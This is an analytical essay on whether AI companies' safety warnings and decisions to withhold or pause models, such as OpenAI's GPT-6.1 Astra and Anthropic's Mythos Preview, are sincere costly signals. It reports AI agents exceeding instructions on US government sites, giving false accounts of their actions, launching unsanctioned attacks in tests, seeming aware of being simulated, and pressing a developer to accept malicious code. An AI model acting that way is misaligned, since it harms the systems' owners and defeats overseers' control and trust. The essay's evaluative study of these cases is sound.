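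OpenAI seems to have lost little by cancelling the model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the expected model as a major improvement, especially at working without human help. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before. If customers would have paid 100 for the new model and would still pay 80 for the existing ones, OpenAI lost 20, the same amount the bluffer loses under restricted access.

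OpenAI also kept most of its investment. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the company planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. The Associated Press therefore called the decision a delay. Jackson still expected the decision to hurt OpenAI, since it came on the eve of DevDay, the company's conference for software developers, and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Users can easily make such promises without keeping them, and how many of them left is unknown.

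Jackson predicted that people would call the decision a stunt to excite investors and the public, but doubted that it was one, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Other audiences might have welcomed the decision more. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the following day, and OpenAI had just disclosed several incidents involving its agents. A reputation for caution probably helped OpenAI more that week than it would have at almost any other time, so a calculated gesture is more plausible than the confession alone would suggest.

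Ordinary quality control would also explain the decision. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account of what it did is a poor product, and it would harm OpenAI's own customers first. Most of the harm to OpenAI would then be commercial, so withholding the agent would make business sense. The warning would still be true, but it would be little evidence of how OpenAI would handle a model that served its customers well but endangered other people.

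OpenAI's treatment of its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, raises the same doubt. On the day the news broke, the UK AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models. The institute noted that the model often seemed aware it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it had described as real. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market. When a developer holds back a model for being worse than the previous one, its standard depends on how bad the previous one was.

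Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. Baronchelli added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Without knowing that likelihood, outsiders cannot estimate *H*, so they cannot tell whether the decision cost OpenAI money or saved it.

### Pausing training

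OpenAI had made a different kind of sacrifice a few days earlier, when it paused the training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. In one case, agents found developer keys for retrieving Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department site, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

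OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. It had already halted development in July, after the attack on Hugging Face.

A training pause is harder to assess than a withheld product. The company has no finished model to sell, so the lost revenue lies in the future, and outsiders can't check whether training has stopped in its data centres. OpenAI's condition for resuming also let the company decide for itself whether it was confident enough.

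OpenAI may have had less choice than the announcement implied. Florida's attorney general had sued it in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked a judge to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) relays a statement from OpenAI that it paused after that filing, though the filing may not have caused the pause. A company that expects to be stopped gives up less by stopping first. In the running example, if there is a 60% chance that a court would block the model anyway, the bluffer's expected loss from volunteering to withhold it falls from 100 to 40. That is less than the 50 it gains from being believed, so the bluffer volunteers too.

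Anthropic's delay two months later had no such trigger, according to Amodei. In the second part of his essay on pacing, he announced on 30 November that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

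Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated how much this would delay dangerous capabilities. Their model gave a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though they thought that slightly too low. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's research continued in the meantime, so the later training run can use better methods.

They expected a larger effect from another of Anthropic's commitments, which is to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve the capabilities of later ones. They estimated that if Anthropic kept to this throughout the period of rapid acceleration, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. This wait has a larger effect despite being shorter because it recurs with every model and slows the research itself.

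These estimates measure benefits to the world, which can differ from the costs to a company. A developer could delay a model and lose half its customers without improving safety, if its competitors carried on. Continuing research during a delay probably reduces the commercial loss as well as the effect on capabilities. Six weeks of Anthropic's reported revenue would come to about $7.5 billion, but the company kept selling its existing models, so it gave up only the extra revenue a new model would have brought in during that time.

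On LessWrong, a commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the pause was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be spending the time on later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway, in which case it had given up nothing by pausing. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would expose such a trick, and a third noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That move is harder to explain as a normal gap between training runs, because those researchers would otherwise have been improving the product.

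The public statement alone doesn't show how long the delay would have been without any concern about safety. Outside evaluators could settle this by comparing the delay with the company's earlier schedule, and Anthropic has begun working with some who have roughly the access of employees. Employees could make the same comparison, but they own shares and so have a financial interest in the answer.

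### Why one sacrifice may not predict the next

In October 2026, Amodei answered Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI with a list of nine decisions that he said had made AI safer to Anthropic's disadvantage. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports several of them. Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June, and Amodei thought this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". It also turned away Chinese-controlled companies, and its safeguards against biological weapons are strict enough that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point against Anthropic.

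The biological safeguards are perhaps the most persuasive example of a cost to the company. Anthropic loses business whenever they frustrate a legitimate researcher into switching to a competitor, and they make the product look fussy instead of powerful. Refusing Chinese-controlled customers also loses sales, but it may win goodwill in Washington.

A chief executive's list of his own sacrifices is bound to be favourable, even if every item is accurate. To judge Anthropic's record, one would also need to know when the company put revenue first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that are hard to see from outside.

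Even a complete record might not be a reliable guide to the future. In their study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries, Patell and Guest name two problems that weaken costly signals. The power shift problem is that a signal sent today must remain convincing after the sender becomes far more powerful. A sender's restraint under ordinary constraints reveals little about how it would behave without them, and a sum that looks enormous now could be trivial after AI has transformed the economy. The type shift problem is that the sender's aims may change, not least because power changes people.

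The power shift problem also applies to companies, on a smaller scale. Suppose a developer would lose a reputation worth 200 if it broke its promises by releasing a dangerous model. If the model would earn 100 and bring 70 in harm, the developer would gain only 30 by releasing it, so it keeps its word. If a later model would earn 1,000 with the same harm, the gain would be 930, which is more than the reputation is worth, so the developer would no longer have enough reason to hold the model back. Anthropic gave up an unknown amount in 2022, when it had hardly any revenue, so that decision is weak evidence of what it would do with a model worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 decision is more recent, but only the value of one upgrade was at stake.

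Patell and Guest also discuss foreclosure guarantees, actions that make a later betrayal difficult or impossible. A developer could come close to giving one by destroying the weights of a model it considered too dangerous, though it could still train another. OpenAI instead kept GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for further work. That is reasonable if the faults can be fixed, but it leaves the company free to change its mind.

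They are more hopeful about cases where the audience is unsure to begin with. An adversary that doubts whether the United States could or would threaten its survival may need only a little reassurance, and several imperfect measures together may be enough. The same holds for a developer's audience, because a signal can be useful even if it doesn't perfectly distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Suppose a regulator thinks a developer's model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If every developer of a dangerous model would withhold it, and half of those with harmless models would too, an announcement that the model is being withheld should raise the regulator's estimate of danger from 50% to 67%, which might be enough to justify sending in testers.

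### What words alone can cost

Executives can warn of catastrophe in general terms without withholding a product or pausing a training run. These warnings seemed harmless to their companies at first, but have since hurt them in court.

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they cite documented cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems, as well as the companies' own statements that the technology might one day destroy humanity. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) presents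 the case as a way to stop systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks.

The complaint uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- using AI systems to build ever better versions of themselves;
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
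- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their makers may be unable to contain.

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. They quote Altman's 2015 remark that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", which he followed by predicting great companies in the meantime. They cite Amodei's 2025 estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". By mid-November no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

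Altman's remark is what CSET calls an inadvertently costly signal. He could hardly have foreseen in 2015 that lawyers would quote him 11 years later, so the lawsuit doesn't make the remark more credible as a statement of what he believed then. But the lawsuit could affect what executives say from now on, because a chief executive who talks about extinction in 2027 will know that the remark may be quoted in a complaint, and will presumably want a reason to make it anyway.

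This kind of cost may discourage the wrong companies from issuing warnings. A developer that publicly predicted an accident will struggle to argue afterwards that nobody could have foreseen it. This matters much more to a company whose model is dangerous, because a harmless model is unlikely to cause the accident. Suppose that a warning adds 40 to the expected legal costs of a developer with a dangerous model and 5 to those of a developer with a harmless one, and that being believed is worth 20 to either. Only the developer of the harmless model then gains by warning, so the only warnings the public hears are false.

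Other parts of the law give companies a reason to warn. Courts can hold a manufacturer liable for failing to warn people about a danger it knew of, and this risk also falls mainly on companies whose products are dangerous. Whether a warning raises or lowers a company's legal risk overall depends on the kind of warning. Telling customers that an agent may exceed its instructions could protect the company that sells it, because they can take precautions. That reasoning doesn't apply to a warning that AI might kill everyone, which gives customers nothing to act on.

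Saying little may not protect a company from this lawsuit either. Meta is a defendant even though LeCun spent years mocking such fears while he was its chief AI scientist. If Altman's and Amodei's words help plaintiffs sue the whole industry, competitors bear some of the cost of their warnings.

Companies that act on their warnings can also end up in court. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Other plaintiffs want a judge to make the leading developers stop. A developer that slows down alone, as Anthropic said it had in November, is less exposed to a charge of collusion but can lose customers to its competitors.

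## Whether the danger was real: Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can make a genuine sacrifice because of a danger that turns out not to exist. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release in April 2026, is the best case for testing whether a warning was accurate as well as sincere, because Anthropic made specific claims about flaws in other people's software and some of those people checked the claims.

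### From the leak to the launch

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of the model on 24 February 2026, after spending 24 hours testing whether it might damage the company's own systems. The company had never taken this precaution before, according to its *System Card* (2026). A draft announcement then leaked. WaveSpeed's *Claude Mythos Cybersecurity Capabilities* quotes the draft's claim of "dramatically higher scores" on cybersecurity tests. The draft contained no figures or methods, so readers could not check the claim.

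When Anthropic launched the model on 7 April, it claimed two skills that are easy to confuse. The model could find vulnerabilities, the flaws that could let an attacker into a program, and write exploits, the working attacks that use those flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that it could do both in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking. The skills came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers' models would probably acquire them too.

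The system card was less alarming than this suggests. Anthropic judged that the catastrophic risks it tracks, such as help with biological weapons, remained low, and said in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. The decision to withhold it was a new judgement, whereas the extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 had followed from a threshold Anthropic set in advance.

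The card also warned about the model's own conduct. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but early versions had occasionally taken reckless actions, and the model's hacking skill made such actions more serious. The UK AI Security Institute later found that a Claude Mythos model had pressed a real developer to accept malicious code, which suggests that this concern was justified.

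Anthropic supplied the model through Project Glasswing, whose eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access. All of them could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

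### What outsiders could check at first

Outsiders could inspect a few of the claims immediately because the people who maintain the programs had already fixed the flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another had sat for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model had clearly found flaws that experts and testing tools had missed, but these examples are weaker evidence of potential catastrophe. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack.

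Readers had to take the rest on trust because Anthropic withheld the details of unpatched flaws, which made up more than 99% of the total. Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity ratings in 89% of cases. Anthropic based its claim that the model had found thousands of serious flaws partly on extrapolation from that sample.

The makers of every major operating system and browser fix flaws in their products every month, so finding flaws in all of them is not unusual by itself. It would be more unusual for one model to find so many within weeks and build attacks on them with little help. Apple, Google and Microsoft were partners and could tell whether Anthropic had found anything in their products. They had some reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, but lying about their software would have been risky.

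Anthropic also published hashes of some of the documents it was withholding. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Nobody can recover the text from the code, but even a slight change to the text would produce a different code. When Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can therefore confirm that the company already had it in April. This lets others later check a claim they would otherwise have had to take largely on trust. However, Anthropic's deadline for revealing a document is 135 days after it reports the flaw to the software's maintainer, so there is no deadline for flaws it hasn't reported.

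Public records were of little use in the first weeks. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, searched them in April. According to daily.dev, he found 40 entries possibly linked to Anthropic's researchers but could tie only one directly to Glasswing.

In June the security expert Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and objected that Anthropic was refusing to release details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic replies that publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers. Researchers conventionally wait 90 days after finding a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch appears, before publishing details, so that users have time to update.

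This is a good reason to withhold the details of a particular flaw, but it doesn't fully answer Schneier. Anthropic could have asked outsiders to test a random sample of its findings and published only the proportion that were real, which would have been useless to attackers.

### The UK government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could test the model itself, so it did not need Anthropic's list of flaws. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into small systems and retrieve hidden pieces of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

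The second test simulated an attack on a company's network, with 32 steps from first exploration to full control. The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview failed a separate simulation of an attack on an industrial system.

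The institute tested a newer version in May. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that it completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial system in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) says Glasswing partners had received this version in April. The institute's first results had therefore understated the capabilities of the model the partners were using.

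Neither network had anyone defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded from its first tests that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This danger is narrower than the April announcement might suggest, but many organisations probably have weak defences.

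### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them on exploits, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

Some observers had seen little difference between the two models. Epoch AI explains that they had often looked at results from the weaker early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Epoch AI's own comparison isn't fully independent of Anthropic, which supported the development of two of the tests that contributed most to the result and designed another.

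Anthropic's most dramatic figure came from a Firefox test that gave each model five attempts at each of 50 crashes. Mythos Preview produced working exploits in 181 of 250 attempts, and Opus 4.6 produced two. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) points out that the crashes were already known and that the test removed some of Firefox's defences. According to the system card, nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws. The improvement over Opus 4.6 was large, but the 72% success rate does not apply to an ordinary copy of Firefox.

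This evidence matters because the model's skill at writing exploits was a primary reason Anthropic restricted access to it, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

It is less clear whether the model was also much better at finding flaws. AISLE, an AI security company, reported that small models anyone can download could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had presented. But Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that AISLE's researchers had shown those models the relevant sections of code. Spencer Whitman of Gray Swan, another security company, told Nolan that the hard part was finding weak points among millions of lines of code.

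One could cut a large program into pieces and show each to a small model, but false alarms would become a problem. If one of 10,000 pieces contained a real flaw and the model wrongly flagged 2% of the others, someone would have to investigate about 200 false alarms to find it.

Results from curl, a tool for transferring data, are also evidence against a large advance. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview produced five findings, one of which was a real but minor flaw. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer, saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. By contrast, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

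These totals depend on effort as well as skill, so a company that searches ten times as hard and finds ten times as many flaws may not have a better model. Epoch AI found that reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching. Models on general sale were also finding many flaws. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code.

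Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. XBOW, a security company that tested Mythos, called it "a major advance" and substantially better at finding candidate flaws, according to The Hacker News (2026). Epoch AI takes a middle view, which seems the most reasonable. It thinks the model's main advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

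### How the findings held up

By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. Anthropic reported that 90.6% were real and that 1,094, or 62.4%, deserved a high or critical rating. These results make April's claim of thousands of serious flaws plausible. Glasswing partners reported more than 10,000 other serious flaws in their own software, but outsiders mostly cannot check them.

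The outside firms had not examined 21,119 of the model's candidate vulnerabilities. Those they did examine were probably not a random sample, so a smaller share of the rest may be real. But even if only half of the unexamined ones were real, the total would still exceed 12,000 vulnerabilities, most of them less serious.

Mythos Preview's severity ratings were less accurate than its findings. Help Net Security describes 27 vulnerabilities that had received public identifiers. The model had rated eight of them critical, and only one kept that rating after independent scoring and the maintainers' assessment. The model's ratings differed from these reassessments in 14 cases and were too high in 13 of those. Some attacks would have required privileges that few intruders have, which is hard to tell from source code alone. The sample is small, but the 48% agreement is far below the 89% that Anthropic's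 contractors had found.

By 22 May, Anthropic had also sent maintainers 1,129 unreviewed reports at their request. By November, curl had received 45 reports from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Stenberg had analysed 34 of them. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were minor ones and nine awaited a decision, so about three quarters of the settled reports were wrong. Curl is an unusually hard case, since people and programs had already removed most of its real flaws. Even so, the result suggests that the high accuracy Anthropic reported elsewhere depended a lot on people screening the findings.

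### How many flaws people fixed

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) pointed out how few of the reported flaws had been fixed. On 2 November Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, only 15 more than in September, although total findings had grown by nearly 12,000. VulnCheck called this "a staggering failure".

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared these figures with Anthropic's and found that the two companies were counting different things. Anthropic (2026) reported 629 flaws as patched, including some that the maintainers had fixed without replying to the report.

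| Fixes counted, 2 November 2026 | Compared with | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked fixed in the ledger | All 37,966 findings | 0.6% |
| 217 marked fixed in the ledger | 5,276 ledger entries, without duplicates and withdrawals | 4.1% |
| 629 patched by maintainers | 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers | 12.4% |

The first percentage is misleading, because maintainers can't be expected to fix flaws that nobody has told them about. The last is fairer, and it had doubled from 6% in May. It still leaves out whatever Microsoft, Cisco and other partners quietly fixed in their own products. It can also overstate users' protection, because a patch doesn't protect them until they install it. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its critique with an advertisement.

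A low repair rate is evidence against Glasswing as a way to make software safer, but not against the warning. If the flaws are real, a model that can find them is more dangerous while they remain unrepaired. Anthropic said in May that the main difficulty was now checking and repairing flaws rather than finding them, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

### Other reasons to restrict access

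Anthropic may also have lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone who would have wanted the model. The price fits this explanation. Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Mythos Preview cost five times as much, perhaps because it took far more computing to run. Access also widened over time, as one would expect if Anthropic was adding capacity.

The terms of the programme fit less well with a shortage of computing capacity. The $100 million in free usage would pay for 800 billion tokens of output at the later price, and a company short of computers would normally sell that capacity. It would also have little reason to restrict partners to cybersecurity work when it could have limited how much they used the model. A shortage may still have made the decision easier. Settling the question would require Anthropic's internal forecasts of demand and capacity.

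The commercial explanation has somewhat better support. Glasswing gave about 50 organisations an average of $2 million each in free usage, with listed prices for use after that, and many were organisations any AI company would want as customers. Within weeks, Anthropic also launched Claude Security, a product for finding flaws. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. If so, Anthropic gave up less by withholding it than the announcement implied.

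On the other hand, some security experts wanted Anthropic to release the model so that every defender could use it. A release would have reached more customers, and the company could have presented it as a public service. Amodei later estimated that Anthropic lost much of a several-month lead by withholding the model. That also suggests a real sacrifice, though he has the most reason to make that claim.

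### Competitors and general release

Graham expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 18 months of the launch. OpenAI was already preparing one for a restricted group. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, as Epoch AI estimated, a typical leading model would have matched it in about November 2026, near the early end of Graham's range.

Anthropic responded to the US restrictions in June by saying that GPT-5.5 and other models already had the ability in question. This suggests that competitors caught up even sooner. That ability may have been narrower than Mythos Preview's full range of skills, but if it wasn't, Mythos Preview's lead lasted only weeks.

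On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet developed and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it released Claude Mythos 5 and, for general use, Claude Fable 5. Either the safeguards were nearly ready on 2 June or Anthropic accepted weaker ones than it had described. A US directive then forced it to disable Fable 5 worldwide temporarily, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*.

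The system card for Mythos Preview had described how safeguards for general release would work. Monitoring programs would sort requests by risk and block those that are almost never innocent, such as requests for self-spreading malware, along with most requests for exploits. The card did not propose blocking searches for vulnerabilities outright, because they are usually legitimate. Glasswing partners faced monitoring but no automatic blocking.

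In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its scheme for verified security professionals. Members could apply for one of three levels of access, with fewer blocks than ordinary customers faced. The November models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying system. Anthropic sells Fable to the public with strong safeguards and supplies Mythos to approved organisations. Between April and November, Anthropic went from restricting who could have the model at all to restricting what most customers could do with it.

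### Whether attackers benefited

The number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's count passed 100,000 on 13 November. Another tracker had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for vulnerabilities, but credits Anthropic with only 442 of them, about 0.5% of the year's total. AI changed security research much as Anthropic had warned, but little of the visible change came directly from Mythos.

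VulnCheck also found that attackers were still exploiting about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities. If that share holds while the number of recorded vulnerabilities doubles, the number exploited also doubles, from 670 to roughly 1,400. However, Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of exploited vulnerabilities, warns against dividing the exploited count by the recorded count. More organisations can now register vulnerabilities, so the recorded total can rise even if software and attackers stay the same. The percentage is therefore poor evidence either that attacks doubled or that nothing happened.

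Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. Garrity considers this a sign that the danger was overstated. But Anthropic normally withholds a flaw's details until a fix is available or the disclosure deadline has passed, so successful disclosure would also produce a low figure. In July a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was helping people find vulnerabilities more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

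### Which parts of the warning were right

Anthropic was right about the danger it gave as a main reason for restricting the model. Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at turning software flaws into working attacks, and the UK government's tests confirmed that it could carry out long attacks on poorly defended networks. The company was also roughly right about how soon others would catch up. But it overstated the severity of many individual flaws, and its suggestion that the model was far ahead at finding them has not been proven.

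The wave of damaging attacks that Anthropic feared had not clearly appeared in the exploitation figures by December. Anthropic had predicted these attacks if companies released similar models without safeguards. The leading developers mostly kept some safeguards in place, so this part of the warning remains untested. The two months of restricted access did give some defenders a useful head start. Schneier acknowledges that attackers can never again use the 271 flaws Mozilla fixed.

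## How buyers and the public read warnings

Most people who heard about Mythos Preview in April 2026 saw a headline about a company that had built something too dangerous to release, and few read the model's system card or the British government's tests. If warnings work as advertising, such headlines should make people think more highly of the product, and perhaps want it. The simpler guess is that they scare people away. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested both ideas using warnings about cigarettes, medicines and television programmes, and a few researchers have run experiments on how people react to warnings about AI.

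### Warnings about other products

*Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (Steinhart, Carmon and Trope, 2013) provides the most direct evidence that a warning can increase sales. In one of its four experiments, 71 smokers in Israel saw an advertisement for an unfamiliar brand of cigarettes, with or without a health warning, and could then order packs at $2 each. Smokers who expected delivery within 24 hours ordered fewer packs if they had seen the warning, but among those who expected to wait three months, smokers who had seen it ordered about six times as many packs as those who had not.

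In another experiment, women who used artificial sweeteners saw an advertisement for one and were offered it either immediately or two weeks later. The researchers also asked men to rate a hair-loss medicine either immediately or two weeks after seeing an advertisement that did or didn't mention weight gain as a side effect.

| Product | Participants | Measure | No delay: without warning / with warning | After a delay: without warning / with warning |
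|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 71 | Packs ordered | 3.00 / 0.75 | 0.87 / 5.16 |
| Artificial sweetener | 74 | Packages ordered | 5.50 / 0.33 | 0.80 / 2.92 |
| Hair-loss medicine | 76 | Attractiveness out of 7 | 4.29 / 3.17 | 3.35 / 4.94 |

Steinhart and colleagues think a warning reminds people of a side effect but also makes the advertisement look balanced and therefore honest. People think about distant things in more general terms, so over time the side effect fades from memory and the impression of honesty remains. The trust ratings for the hair-loss advertisement fit this account. The warning made no difference to trust at first, but after two weeks the average rating was 4.88 out of 7 with the warning and 3.35 without it. In the remaining experiment, 34 men all saw a warning about an erectile-dysfunction medicine. Those who expected the medicine to go on sale the following year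 found it more attractive, and worried less about side effects, than those who expected it soon.

These effects are suspiciously large. In the three experiments in the table, the way the warning's effect changed with the delay accounted for 12% to 16% of the variation in responses, which is a lot for a small part of an advertisement. Each group had only about 18 people, and an experiment that small has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is nearly as large as the standard deviation, the usual spread of the answers. It will mostly detect a smaller effect when chance has exaggerated it. In the group that ordered 5.16 packs on average, the standard deviation was 7.38, so a few people with very large orders probably produced much of the result.

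If the effect is real, a withholding announcement is well suited to produce it, because the public can't buy the model straight away. People who read about Mythos Preview in April had to wait until June for a model of the same class. By then they might have remembered that the company was careful but forgotten the danger it had warned about. But the researchers' explanation depends on people treating the danger as secondary to what the product does. They may not see AI's dangers that way, since breaking into computers was one of the things Mythos Preview did best, and few people would think of human extinction as a side effect.

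The researchers also tried telling people that a warning was voluntary, but most participants in those pilot studies didn't believe it. The extra trust in the main experiments therefore probably came from the advertisement looking balanced, not from gratitude to a company for volunteering bad news. AI developers do volunteer most of their warnings, which could earn them more trust than cigarette companies get or make people wonder about their motives.

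Warnings can also attract people by making something seem forbidden. In 1996 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack found that warning labels made violent television programmes more appealing. This fits a "forbidden fruit" theory, in which people want what others tell them to avoid, better than a "tainted fruit" theory, in which they avoid what sounds harmful. Warnings from an authority such as the US Surgeon General seem especially likely to have this effect, perhaps because people resent official instructions about what to watch. A label that only gives a fact, such as the amount of fat in a food, is less likely to provoke them.

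This finding probably applies to some individual users, who might enjoy trying a model with a dangerous reputation, but less well to a bank's purchasing committee. An AI developer describing its own product's risks is also not much like the Surgeon General. The US government's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June are a closer match, because an outside authority was telling people what they couldn't have.

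### Admitting a fault

Advertisers sometimes mention a weakness on purpose, which marketing researchers call two-sided advertising. A 2006 meta-analysis by Martin Eisend, which pooled the results of earlier experiments, found that it generally made the advertiser more credible. More credibility does not always lead to more sales, however, because the customer has also learned about a fault.

The effect of a warning may depend on whether the speaker also answers the problem. In persuasion experiments on subjects other than advertising, messages that raised an objection and rebutted it were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Messages that raised an objection without rebutting it were less persuasive than one-sided messages and no more credible. A developer that announces a danger together with its safeguards is using the first approach. A chief executive who says that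 AI might kill everyone and that nobody yet knows how to prevent it is using the second, which would probably make a sales message less persuasive.

The kind of fault a warning describes also matters. *Counterfinality*, a psychology paper, examines why people sometimes think a product works better because it has a drawback. One explanation is that the drawback and the benefit tend to go together, so ice cream with more calories could seem tastier. This is the closest thing in consumer research to the idea that danger implies power. The explanation likewise applies to a warning that a model can hack, but not to a warning that it invents facts.

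A warning can also change what people think of the company without improving their opinion of the product. *From Product Disclosure to Brand Trust*, a paper on food labelling, separates these judgements. A prominent warning that a drink is full of sugar can put people off the drink but also suggest that the company is open with its customers, who might then buy something else from it. Similarly, an AI developer's warning about a model it has withheld could help sell its other models, and a study that measured only interest in the withheld model would miss this.

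### Experiments on AI warnings

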